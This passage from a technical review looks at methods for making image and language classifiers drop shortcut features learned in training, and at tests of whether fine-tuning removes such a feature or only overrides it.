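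Lubana and colleagues' own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the usual loss. The first term raises the loss on images with the cue at points along the straight line back to the old weights, which pushes the network towards a different kind of solution. The second makes the average activations for each class similar with and without the cue. The method worked well on the clothing images but less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original CIFAR-100 images had the cue, the network still followed it on 46% of images that paired the cue with a random photograph.

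The comparison favours the new method because the method's extra terms use images that contain the cue, while the other methods use only images without it. Fine-tuning on the same number of images with random clothing would be a fairer baseline, and the calculation above suggests it would do much better.

### Training a second model on what the first one ignored

All these methods need images in which the simple feature is absent or uninformative. Morwani and colleagues avoid this requirement with a method called OrthoP. It finds the few directions that determine a first model's output, removes them from the data by projection, and trains a second model on the rest.

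In their experiments, the inputs are the 2,048 activations of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and each model is a network with one hidden layer. In one version, the directions to remove come from the largest components of the model's first-layer weights. The table also shows how different the models' mistakes are. A score of 0% means that the more accurate model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, and 100% means that they share no mistakes.

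| Dataset | Directions removed | Accuracy, first model | Accuracy, second model | Different mistakes, two ordinary models | Different mistakes, first and second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and photographs | 1 | 99.69% | 98.95% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 90.29% | 89.92% | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 10 | 79.67% | 71.93% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 72.02% | 69.63% | 7.0% | 12.3% |

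The second models were nearly as accurate as the first on most datasets, so the first models had left a lot of useful information unused. The average of the two models' outputs was more resistant to random noise than the average from two independently trained models. An earlier method, which discourages models from responding to the same changes in the input, gave generally similar results.

The two models still shared at least 85% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one. High accuracy on digits and photographs doesn't show that the second model used the photograph. Removing one direction may leave information about the digit in others. Elazar and colleagues, for example, had to erase many directions from BERT before probes could no longer detect a property. Testing the second model on re-paired images would show whether it follows the digit or the photograph. If it still followed the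 digit, the researchers could remove more directions and train a third model.

OrthoP also leaves the first model unchanged. It produces a second model that may use the photograph, but someone still has to decide which model to trust when the two disagree.

### Replacing a feature or adding a route around it

When retraining changes a network's answers, the network may have lost the old feature or only learned to override it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reviews recent work suggesting that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to what a model already represents. Shallow edits would help explain why a little further fine-tuning can undo a language model's training to refuse harmful requests.

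Last-layer retraining keeps the old feature because it freezes all the layers that compute it, so putting back the old last layer would restore the old behaviour exactly. The new last layer may also still partly use the old feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. Retraining set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, but it kept some units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

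The accuracies after retraining are also suspicious. The network correctly classified 95.8% of benign and 98.6% of malignant images with patches, but only 77.7% and 85.8% of those without. An uninformative patch shouldn't improve accuracy. The researchers had pasted the patches onto the malignant images themselves, so the network may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's behaviour can change without reversing earlier changes to its weights. The researchers edited a model's weights along a chosen direction to change its behaviour, then fine-tuned it. In some cases the behaviour largely reverted, but fine-tuning undid only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but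 this change was almost at right angles to the one that would have reversed the edit, so the model must have recovered its old behaviour in another way. However, the researchers made this edit by hand, and a feature that a network learns from data may be spread more widely through its weights.

A feature that remains in the network after fine-tuning may not affect the output. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head (a unit that selects which parts of an image to combine) that focused on text in the corner of chest X-rays in 123 of 200 images. After all the layers were fine-tuned, the head still focused on the text in 121 of those 123. They point out that the text was correlated with disease in the training data, so training did not penalise the head's focus on it.

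In a similar model, switching off this head and two others changed 9.8% of predictions on images where the head focused on the corner, and 11.7% on the other images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. But the results are equally consistent with the text having little effect on the predictions. Changing the text in the image and recording the logits would be a better test.

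Fine-tuning can also strengthen a shortcut. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) describes a model for screening eye images that partly relied on signs of the patient's age. Fine-tuning it on a small dataset where age and disease were correlated left overall performance about the same, but more than doubled the drop in performance when the test compared patients of similar age. Fine-tuning on a larger dataset improved performance without increasing this drop. The datasets differed in both size and how strongly age predicted disease, so it is unclear why the results differed. *FiLoRA* (2026), which tests a method of the same name for controlling which features a model relies on, also reports that ordinary fine-tuning left models strongly dependent on shortcut cues.

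A shortcut that a network learns during fine-tuning may be removable afterwards. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtract a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components ordered by size, and delete the smallest. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. The shortcut and the task therefore seem to be partly separate in the weights, although Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary.

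A conflict test can't show whether the retrained network uses only the photograph or both the photograph and the digit, just as it couldn't distinguish "A alone" from sign(2A + B). A better test is to show the network digits with an uninformative photograph and see whether its answers still follow the digit. If the network no longer uses the digit at all, randomising the digit while keeping the photograph fixed should also leave every logit unchanged.

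Copying the digit's activations from one image to another, especially at several layers, is more informative than finding the digit with a probe, because probes can often read simple features from untrained networks. If the copied digit changes the activations in the middle of the network but never the logits, the network still computes the feature but no longer uses it for its answer.

Another test is to train the network briefly on images where the digit predicts the label again. If it returns to using the digit faster than a network that has only learned the photograph, it probably kept some of what it had learned about the digit. The comparison network is needed because digits are easy to learn, so a quick return alone would be weak evidence.

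Kirichenko and colleagues report a case of this kind for shape and texture. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs had a shape bias of 34.7%. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, a network trained this way had a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly below the 21.4% of a standard network. But it still recognised objects in drawings and other unusual styles more accurately than the standard network did (25.6% compared with 23.8%). Fine-tuning had apparently given texture priority again without removing everything the network had learned about shape.
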